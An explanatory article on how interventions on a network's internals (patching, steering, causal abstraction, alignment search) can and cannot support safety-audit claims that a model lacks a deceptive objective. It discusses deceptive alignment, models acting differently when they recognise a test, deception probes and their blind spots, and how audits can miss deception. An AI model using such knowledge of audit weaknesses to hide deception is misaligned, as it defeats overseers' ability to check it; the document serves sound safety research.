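# What intervention-based interpretability evidence can support in AI safety audits and safety cases

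## Interventions on a network's internals, audits and safety cases

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Its most direct method is the intervention, in which researchers change some of the numbers a network computes partway through a run, let the run continue, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. Safety auditors have taken an interest because testing a model only from the outside has a known weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the usual behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other goal.

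An auditor would most like to establish that a model lacks a deceptive objective, meaning a goal it pursues while misleading its developers or users about that goal. Whether experiments on a network's internals can support this claim depends on what each kind of experiment shows.

### Patching, ablation and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

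Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for non-experts, gives a simple example. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the answer in that context. If the output stays at "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else. In research, experimenters repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

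To put a number on the effect, Barez and colleagues take some score M of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Rome" and for "Paris", and subtract:

effect of component = M(ordinary run) − M(run with the component's activation replaced)

Ablation removes or neutralises a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or an average value, and can show that the model needs the component for a task. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance lost. If a model scores 0.90 on a task and 0.18 after the ablation, the necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8. They advise comparing this drop with the drop from ablating random components of the same size, since damage to any part of the model can reduce performance. A small drop is harder to interpret because another pathway may perform the same function. The reverse experiment neutralises everything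 except the chosen components and measures how much of the behaviour remains. According to the survey, a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

Steering adds a chosen direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations. It can show that movement along the direction changes behaviour; *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes it as a test of whether changing a candidate representation changes the distribution of outputs. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) recounts that several groups extracted directions corresponding to truthfulness and raised models' scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark by intervening along them. The higher scores do not establish whether an unsteered model moves along the same direction when it gives a truthful answer.

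### Causal abstraction, with a network that adds

Patching an activation can show that it affects the network's output without showing what it represents. In causal abstraction, the researcher states a hypothesis about what parts of the network represent by writing down a simple algorithm and pairing its variables with those parts. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its partner in the network have corresponding effects.

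*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with a network that takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs their sum. Many algorithms could do this. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores S at some internal location, and then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On a second input, the source (4, 5, 6), the hypothesized algorithm computes S = 9. The researcher runs the base input again but overwrites the location with its activation from the source run. If the location holds S, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean the swap changed nothing, and 15 would suggest that the location already held the source's full sum.

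This kind of patch, which gives one supposed variable the value it had on another input, is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that other researchers call the same operation activation patching or resampling ablation. It is distinctive here because the researcher uses the algorithm to predict the output beforehand.

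One correct output proves little, even in this small case. A network that added b and c first would also output 12 if the swap carried over its b + c, since 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. So would one that added a and c first if the swap carried over its a + c, since 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. The source (4, 7, 1) distinguishes the three algorithms, because the predicted output is 14 if the network adds a and b first, 9 if it adds b and c first, and 7 if it adds a and c first. Most of the effort in designing such a test goes into choosing pairs of inputs on which rival algorithms disagree.

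In its exact form the definition tolerates no failures at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level model). i is an intervention on the network, ω translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers. The part of this translation that assigns activations to variables is called the alignment map, a term unrelated to AI alignment. The adder with digits from 0 to 9 has a thousand inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. A computer can check all of these pairs, but nobody can check every pair of inputs to a deployed language model.

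### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom satisfy the equation everywhere, so researchers report how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set D of base–source pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1{network's output on the base after the swap = algorithm's output on the base after the swap}

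where the sum runs over all pairs in D and 1{…} counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Take the six ordered pairs that three inputs allow, with invented outputs for the network:

| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Network outputs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 7, 1) | 11 + 3 = 14 | 14 | yes |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | yes |
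| (4, 7, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | yes |
| (4, 7, 1) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 12 | no |
| (4, 5, 6) | (4, 7, 1) | 11 + 6 = 17 | 12 | no |

IIA is 4/6, or about 0.67, but this average doesn't show that the two failures differ in kind. In the fifth row the output is the base's own total, as if the swap had done nothing, while in the last row it is the source's total, as if the location held the whole sum.

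In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the experiment on a real model. They trained the twelve-layer language model GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then measured the IIA of several hypotheses at each layer. Up to layer 4 the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the full sum. In between, the "a + b first" hypothesis scored better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But this hypothesis was only partly accurate. The model seems to have been at different stages of the sum for different inputs.

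Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70 per cent would indicate a mostly correct account or a completely misleading one. It is impossible to tell from the number alone, so they propose assigning different inputs to different hypotheses and reporting how many inputs the combination explains at a given accuracy. They also show why a perfect score can be uninformative. The hypothesis that some internal state holds the complete answer reached 100 per cent at every layer, but it makes no claim about how the model computed that answer.

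### Distributed alignment search

So far we have assumed that the location of S is known. In practice researchers have to find it, and it rarely coincides with a tidy group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit carries a mixture of both. On the input (0, 1) the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds them, subtracts 1.8, and reports "true" if the result is positive. If a researcher tries to switch p to true by copying the first unit's value, 0.60, from a run on (1, 1), the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and still reports "false", though the algorithm requires "true". If the researcher first rotates the activations back by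 20 degrees, p and q lie on separate axes, and copying the first coordinate gives the right answer. The network does implement the algorithm, and the first swap failed only because of the choice of axes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks. It goes as follows.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a variable in it, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions in which to look for the variable.
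2. A program generates base–source pairs and uses the algorithm to compute the output that each swap ought to produce.
3. For each pair the program rotates both activations, replaces k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
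4. The researcher measures IIA on held-out pairs, which played no part in learning the rotation.

With R for the rotation, D for a matrix that selects the k coordinates and I for the identity matrix, the swap in the third step is

h_new = R⁻¹((I − D) R h_base + D R h_source)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes four objects and decides whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. DAS found directions for the two equalities with an IIA of 1.00 in its best setting. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. The gap is large, but the tables give IIA on the pairs used for training. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) score the method on new pairs. Auditors should ask for that score, because a search with enough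 freedom may overfit its training pairs. The same caution applies to choosing k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training for several values of k and keeps the best. If a researcher uses the held-out pairs to choose that value, those pairs no longer provide an independent test.

### What an audit does

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has hidden or unwanted objectives. *Spilling the Beans* credits the term to Marks and colleagues, who in 2025 deliberately trained a misaligned model and then judged auditing techniques by how much they helped diagnose it. An auditor may only question the model and read its answers, or may also use the training data and the activations. The auditor needs to find out whether the model has such an objective and, if so, what it is. A classifier applied to the activations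 can address the first question, but it can't describe a goal it wasn't trained to detect.

Examining a network's internals is useful because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small recurrent networks all learned to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. In tests using interchange interventions, the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An observer therefore could not tell from accuracy alone which computation a network used. This is not in itself a sign of danger, since all thirty networks perform the task, but it matters for safety when one of the possible mechanisms is to behave well only while being watched.

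### How a safety case uses the result

A safety case is a document that connects audit findings to a decision. It gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and offshore oil operators wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The main claim might be that a model is safe enough to write code inside one company. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that the model lacks a deceptive objective. The evidence includes test results, records of interventions, and the auditors' report. One argument might be that a model with a deceptive objective would have to represent it somewhere in its activations, that the auditors' method would have found that representation, and that the auditors found none. A reviewer can accept every measurement and still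 reject the claim that the method would have found the representation. A specific reason for rejecting it is called a defeater. For example, the auditors may have searched only the middle layers, or the model's internal state may have differed because it recognised the test.

### Capacity and ordinary use

Suppose an auditor finds a direction in a model's activations and adds it during a conversation, and the model starts to deceive the user. This supports a capacity claim, namely that changing that internal state can produce the behaviour. It would be odd to call the model unsafe on that ground alone, because any model that can write dialogue for a con man has the capacity to produce deceptive text.

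A successful intervention establishes that at least one of a model's internal states has an effect. An auditor usually needs one of two other claims. An ordinary-use claim is that the unmodified model produces the behaviour through that state. A claim of absence, such as "the model lacks a deceptive objective", is that nothing in the model plays this role on any input it will meet. This claim covers every state, so no number of successful swaps establishes it.

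Researchers disagree about how much an intervention shows about a model's ordinary computation. Lincroft and colleagues introduce interventions as showing what a model uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues hold that causal analysis, unlike correlation, ensures that a representation is "actually implicated in model behavior". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues instead that an intervention is causal as a manipulation, but its success need not validate an account of what the unmodified model computes. The survey's position is stronger, because the model does not produce a patched run by itself, and Grant and colleagues show that patches can switch on hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs. Inferring "the network adds a and b first" from "this swap gave 12" therefore requires the further premise that the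 patched run and the ordinary run go through the same parts.

That premise can be tested, at least for small networks. When an intervention shows that a network can use a mechanism, an auditor still needs to know what further evidence would show that the network ordinarily uses it, and whether any amount of evidence could show that a mechanism is absent.

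## Turning a safety claim into something an intervention can test

No experiment can directly test the claim "the model lacks a deceptive objective", because it doesn't specify an activation, a set of inputs or a measurement. Auditors first have to replace it with claims about a particular internal state. Suppose their candidate is a direction in the activations along which deceptive answers differ from honest ones. They could make any of five claims about it, each requiring more evidence than the last.

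1. Readability: a classifier can tell deceptive runs from honest ones by the activations along this direction.
2. Capacity: changing the activations along this direction changes how deceptively the model behaves.
3. Ordinary use: when the unmodified model deceives, it does so through this direction.
4. Coverage: ordinary use holds on every input that matters for the decision, including inputs nobody tested.
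5. Exclusivity: the model has no other internal route to deception.

Readability and capacity are existence claims. Readability means that at least one classifier works, and capacity means that at least one change has an effect, so a single well-run experiment can establish either. Ordinary use is also an existence claim if the auditor restricts it to particular recorded runs, but steering alone does not support it, because a steered run may depend on hidden pathways. Coverage concerns every relevant input, and exclusivity, like any claim of absence, is a universal negative. One counterexample refutes either claim, but no single experiment establishes it, and a long run of successes only makes it more plausible.

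An auditor who wants to show that a model did not deceive has to study a mechanism for deception because the argument for absence relies on one. The argument is that if the model deceives, it does so through a particular direction, and that this direction stayed inactive in the relevant runs, so the model did not deceive in those runs. The first premise requires both coverage and exclusivity. An auditor who has established only readability and capacity can conclude from an inactive direction only that one possible route was inactive.

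### Stating the target before the experiment

Interpretability methods often work in the laboratory but fail in use. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these failures occur because the evidence answers a different question from the one the claim is about. They ask researchers to state three things in terms from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data.

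The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we knew it exactly. For readability, it might be a classifier's accuracy on new pairs of honest and deceptive answers. For capacity, it might be the change in the rate of deceptive answers when the experimenter adds the direction at a given strength. Measuring one of these quantities, however precisely, does not estimate the other.

The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim is about. For steering, this means the direction, layer, token positions, strength and prompts. An auditor should fix all of these in advance, because otherwise they could dismiss each failed steering run as not really a change to the model's deceptiveness. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this circular reasoning with a dialogue. Sofia believes that a quantity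 A causes a quantity B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his attempt only once A stays as it was. The paper proves that if people decide in this way what counts as an intervention, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the observational data.

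The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The three orders of addition all predicted 12 for the adding network, so they formed such a class until a better-chosen source separated them. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet because only one is magnetised. So an auditor who reports a mechanism should also report which rival mechanisms the experiments could have ruled out.

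### Pearl's three levels

Whether evidence can settle a question depends partly on the kind of question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) distinguishes three ascending levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns what goes with what. For example, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something, such as the price of toothpaste. A counterfactual question concerns how a past case would have turned out had something been different. Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

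Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to refusal, a model's declining to carry out a harmful request. Let h be an internal state and let y record whether the model refuses. At the level of association, the researcher checks whether h helps to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This result doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

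At the level of intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the network run, and compares

p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. A difference is evidence that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the intervention targets *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

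At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks which change to h would have made the model refuse. An answer supports a claim about that run, but to extend it to other prompts, the researcher would need a model of how the variables depend on each other. So even evidence at the top level leaves coverage and exclusivity open. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem because evidence of the right kind may still fit several mechanisms equally well.

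### Why evidence does not carry upward

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is the general result behind these limits. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates it as saying that agreement between two causal models at a lower level of the causal hierarchy does not generally imply agreement at a higher one. Small invented networks show how this happens.

Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and that h equals 1 and the model refuses on exactly those prompts. In network A, harmful content sets h to 1, and h triggers the refusal. In network B, an earlier layer recognises the harmful content, sets h to 1, and separately triggers the refusal. Both networks refuse exactly when h is 1, so no number of observations can distinguish them, however accurate the classifier. But if an experimenter sets h to 1 on every prompt, network A refuses all of them, while network B still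 refuses only the harmful half.

The step from intervention to counterfactual fails in a similar way. A language model usually picks its next token partly by chance, so let a fair coin stand for that randomness. Network C refuses on heads, whatever h is. Network D refuses on heads if h is 0 and on tails if h is 1. Both networks refuse half the time whether the experimenter sets h to 0 or 1, so comparing refusal rates shows no difference. But suppose that in a single run h was 0, the coin came up heads and the model refused. Had h been 1 with the same coin flip, network C would still have refused and network D would have complied.

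Neural networks seem to escape this second problem when the claim is about raw activations. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but an experimenter can record the coin toss, rerun the same prompt with a different h, and compute whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues argue, however, that patching replaces a value without specifying what else should stay fixed, and they leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their argument matters most when the claim is about a concept. "Had the model not been trying to deceive, it would have answered differently" cannot be tested directly until someone has shown which change to the activations amounts to not trying to deceive.

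Researchers often write as if their evidence came from a higher level than it did. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Typical cases were a classifier result reported as "the model encodes X" and a patching result reported as "the circuit". Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The share falls to 47 per cent if phrases like "the circuit" are excused as naming habits. The figure concerns wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a verdict on the findings. Still, an auditor who repeats such wording in a report may be making a claim that nobody tested.

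### A direction that is readable but does not control behaviour

The gap between association and intervention occurs in real models. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied it using an effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less risk once they have realized the loss. Walsh and Barkett asked whether a language model represents the difference between open outcomes, such as paper losses, and closed ones, such as realized losses, and whether that representation drives its choices.

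They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an outcome was open or closed ("realized"). They ran 756 pairs through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, averaged the layer-18 activations for each version, and took the difference between the two averages as their direction. On 756 new pairs, the realized version lay further along the direction in 91.1 per cent of cases. On 324 pairs that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment, the figure was 80.6 per cent. By the usual standard of readability, the model holds information about whether an outcome is open or closed.

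The observational data also suggested that the model acts on it. Wagers were about 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, for each standard deviation increase along the direction. But when Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts, such as the topic and the size of the amounts, the difference shrank to about 5 francs, which they could not distinguish from zero. The prompts had produced most of the association, much as in network B.

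They added the direction at the last token of the 648 betting and investment prompts, at four strengths towards "realized" and one towards "paper". The model gave a wager and a risk rating from 1 to 5. At each strength, they could compare the answers to between 473 and 483 prompts with the unsteered answers. The median change in both wager and rating was zero at every strength. Mean wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs with steering towards "realized", but also by 12 francs with steering towards "paper".

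Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the direction tracks the outcome's status but isn't connected to the part of the computation that picks a number. They reject the explanation that they steered too weakly, arguing that steering the opposite way would then have had at least some opposite effect. That argument is unconvincing, because steering too weakly to matter would leave the median at zero either way.

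A positive control can help here by testing the intervention on an outcome it should affect if it works at all. Walsh and Barkett asked the model just to label each scenario as realized or paper. The share it labelled "realized" rose from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent with steering one way and fell to 12.0 per cent with steering the other way, while accuracy stayed close to chance. The control is weak, and it used a slightly different direction and some prompts that repeated the instruction. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that this direction, added at this layer and token, did not reliably control these choices in this model. It does not show that the model never uses the information. An auditor should report a failed intervention with the same limits as a successful one.

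Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar split between detection and control when models answered questions about things that do not exist. From the fifth layer on, one direction separated fake entities from real ones perfectly, but steering along it made the models fabricate more. Another direction, for refusal, controlled behaviour but was a poor detector. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13 to 60 per cent on a held-out test. A direction that fails to steer may therefore lie fairly close to one that steers better, which is another reason to treat a single null result as weak evidence.

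Conversely, a direction can steer a model well even if it comes from a token where a classifier barely beats guessing. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that a prompt instructs Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to tell with lies that the model tells when a scenario only gives it an incentive. At the last token of the prompt, a classifier detected the uninstructed lies with an accuracy of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet the directions that steered best came from that same token. An auditor therefore has to test detection and steering separately.

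### What a deception direction stands in for

Walsh and Barkett could label their prompts with confidence because they had written the status of each outcome into them, but an auditor looking for a deceptive objective has no such labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label a run as strategic deception, an auditor must therefore determine what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith et al. argue that this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no definite answer.

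Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behaviour comes in several kinds. A stick insect deceives by its shape and cannot stop. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, and Smith and colleagues suspect that many deceptive behaviours researchers have trained into models are closer to the dog's, such as giving wrong answers to any user named Alice after fine-tuning to do so. One way to tell the cases apart is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it probably has no view about the owner's beliefs. An auditor can run a similar test by varying a model's prompt, provided the new prompt does not also change what the model itself takes to be true.

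Role-play is a further complication, because researchers often elicit lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, where it may be playing a part without intending to mislead anyone. An observer can guess an animal's goal, such as food or escape, and infer its belief from its action, but a language model's goal and belief are both in doubt. Smith and colleagues expect clearer cases from models that act as agents, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

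Even with perfect labels, deception may have no common internal signature. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. They do not think language models work exactly this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a shared internal cause. If deception arose like this, an auditor might search every layer for a deception direction, find none, and clear a model that deceives.

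In practice, auditors test a proxy: a direction that separates some set of deceptive examples from some set of honest ones. They then need an argument that links this direction to deception in general, and deception in general to an objective. The evidence for the first link is mixed. Luikham computed one direction from instructed lies and another from uninstructed ones. The cosine between them was 0.52 for fabrications, where the model makes something up, and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The two kinds of lying have something in common but also differ a lot.

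It matters whether the auditor trains a classifier on instructed or uninstructed lies. A classifier that Luikham trained on uninstructed lies recognised instructed ones with an accuracy of 0.98, whereas training on instructed lies gave an accuracy of at most 0.89 on uninstructed ones. When the classifier also had to name the type of lie, training on instructed lies let it identify only 16 per cent of the uninstructed fabrications. This is unfortunate for auditors, who want to find uninstructed lies but can collect instructed ones more easily.

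Without steering, the model's average fabrication score was 6 out of 100 on the prompts that only offered an incentive. Adding the direction from uninstructed lies raised it to 46, and adding the direction from instructed lies raised it to 85. So the instructed direction was better at producing uninstructed fabrication, even though it was worse at detecting it. Luikham also tried to suppress fabrication in the few scenarios where it occurred without steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97 per cent of these answers honest, but random directions of the same size made 35 per cent honest, so an auditor who left out that comparison would overstate the effect. These results come from one model, and another language model scored the answers.

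Other work raises doubts about what such classifiers detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that some of them respond to instructions to deceive, even when the model's answer is correct. That could be useful for monitoring, but it makes the instruction a stand-in for deception, and a model with a deceptive objective of its own would need no instruction. Deception may also be too varied for a single direction to capture. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) bases its training prompts on sixteen types of deception, including bluffs, forgeries and partial truths, and Luikham cites it as evidence that different types can have different representations.

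The remaining step, inferring an objective from deception, needs a separate argument. A model that lies because its prompt tells it to has not shown that it has a lasting goal. And a deceptively aligned model may answer honestly in every conversation the auditors try, in which case activations recorded during lies might reveal little about its goal.

An auditor can still strengthen the case for a stand-in by checking what else it might represent. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label such as "honesty" applies to a direction only relative to the examples that produced it. If the honest examples were also more formal, the direction could equally be labelled "formality". The auditor can therefore build further sets of examples that separate deception from each plausible rival, such as role-play, obedience or the topic of the conversation, and check whether the direction still follows deception.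 Joshi and colleagues also distinguish a feature that is useful for prediction and steering from one that corresponds to something the model computes with. A useful feature may be enough for a monitor that catches some lies. But to infer that an objective is absent because a direction is inactive, an auditor needs the second kind, because a merely useful feature may be inactive while the model deceives by other means.

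### One audit sentence, rewritten

Suppose a draft audit report contains the sentence "We located the model's deception feature and found it inactive, so the model lacks a deceptive objective." The table gives a precise replacement for each of the five strengths, using invented numbers. No row mentions an objective, because a claim about one requires the separate argument about the stand-in.

| Claim | Precise version | What could support it |
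|---|---|---|
| Readability | On 500 new pairs of honest and deceptive answers, a linear classifier at layer 30 picked out the deceptive answer in 93 per cent. | Association: one experiment on held-out pairs |
| Capacity | Subtracting the layer-30 direction at every token cut the rate of deceptive answers in 200 test scenarios from 40 to 12 per cent. Random directions of the same size cut it to 35 per cent. | Intervention: one experiment with controls |
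| Ordinary use | In 48 of 60 recorded runs in which the unmodified model deceived, it did so through the layer-30 direction. | Counterfactual: reruns of the same prompts with the direction reset, plus evidence that the altered and ordinary runs go through the same parts of the network |
| Coverage | Whenever the model deceives while writing code inside this company, the layer-30 direction is part of the cause. | No single experiment: varied tests, plus an argument that they resemble actual use |
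| Exclusivity | No other internal state can lead the model to deceive on those tasks. | No single experiment: searches for other routes can refute the claim or make it more plausible |

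## How an intervention can succeed without showing how the model works

An intervention can produce the predicted output for reasons unrelated to how the model ordinarily works. The alignment map may be flexible enough to fit any algorithm, or changing an activation may trigger a hidden pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. In both cases, the intervention shows that the model can be made to produce the output this way, but the model may not ordinarily do so.

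### An alignment map that can fit any algorithm

DAS learns a rotation, which is a linear map in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and researchers have reason to want more flexible maps for some networks. Geiger and colleagues, in their essay on computational explanation, mention small recurrent networks that store a list of symbols. A vector's direction records which symbol it is, and its order of magnitude records the symbol's position in the list, so no rotation can put symbol and position on separate axes.

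In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered the case where the map may be any invertible function. They proved, under five assumptions, that for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task, some such map gives an IIA of 100 per cent.

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
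2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output on every input.

These conditions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds almost surely for transformer language models with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that in practice language models can produce every token in their vocabulary.

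The adding network shows how such a map can exist. The base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 7, 1) are the pair that separated the three possible orders of addition. Since different inputs produce different activations, a map can give each input its own code and write that code into every coordinate. When the researcher swaps the coordinate that supposedly holds a + b, that coordinate carries the source's code and the rest carry the base's code. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activation not already in use. A map built to confirm "a + b first" sends the mixture to an activation from which the network outputs 14. Maps built to confirm "b + c first" and "a + c first" send it to activations that give 9 and 7, respectively.

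All three hypotheses then score 100 per cent on the same network. The map works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answer for every swap, so the experiment reveals nothing about the network except that it can output each of these numbers.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train flexible maps, built from neural networks whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. They tested these maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

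The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name if the order is ABAB and the first name if it is ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task.

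A flexible map at the middle layer gave 100 per cent IIA in models of every size while their weights were still random. These models had not been trained on any text, so they could not have been using the algorithm to complete sentences. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained model fails the fifth assumption. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The two smallest models had lower IIA after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become harder for the map to use late in training.

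The scores came from held-out pairs, which did not reveal the problem. A test set with names absent from the map's training set did reveal it, because IIA on that set was low. Held-out pairs are therefore a weak safeguard if they use the same small set of names, topics or phrasings as the training pairs.

A second experiment returned to the four-object equality task and measured IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately. With a flexible map, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers of a small network, but with a linear map it fell substantially at the third. A researcher who saw only the linear result would normally infer that the network had merged the two comparisons by that layer. Flexible maps also reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent on untrained networks.

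The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, for which IIA stayed around 50 per cent whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They think the map was too small, because the first object's identity seems to remain in the activations. Learned maps thus fall short of the accuracy possible under the theorem, but they already score high enough on untrained language models to make a perfect score uninformative.

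### What a restriction on the map restores

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that on a naive account of computation, which lets the observer match physical states to computational states freely, the claim that a system carries out a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues read the new theorem as a stronger argument of the same type, because it holds even when interventions are required to have matching effects. They accept the theorem, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map between the two exists, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

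They illustrate the difference with a small circuit for the four-object task. One part compares the first pair, but no other part uses its result. Another part computes the circuit's output directly from the four inputs. Under a suitable map, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the two results, because the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison. But an experimenter who wants to change the first comparison cannot just overwrite the part that holds it, because the output would stay the same. The experimenter also has to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it ignores the first pair, and this intervention creates the connection between the comparison and the output.

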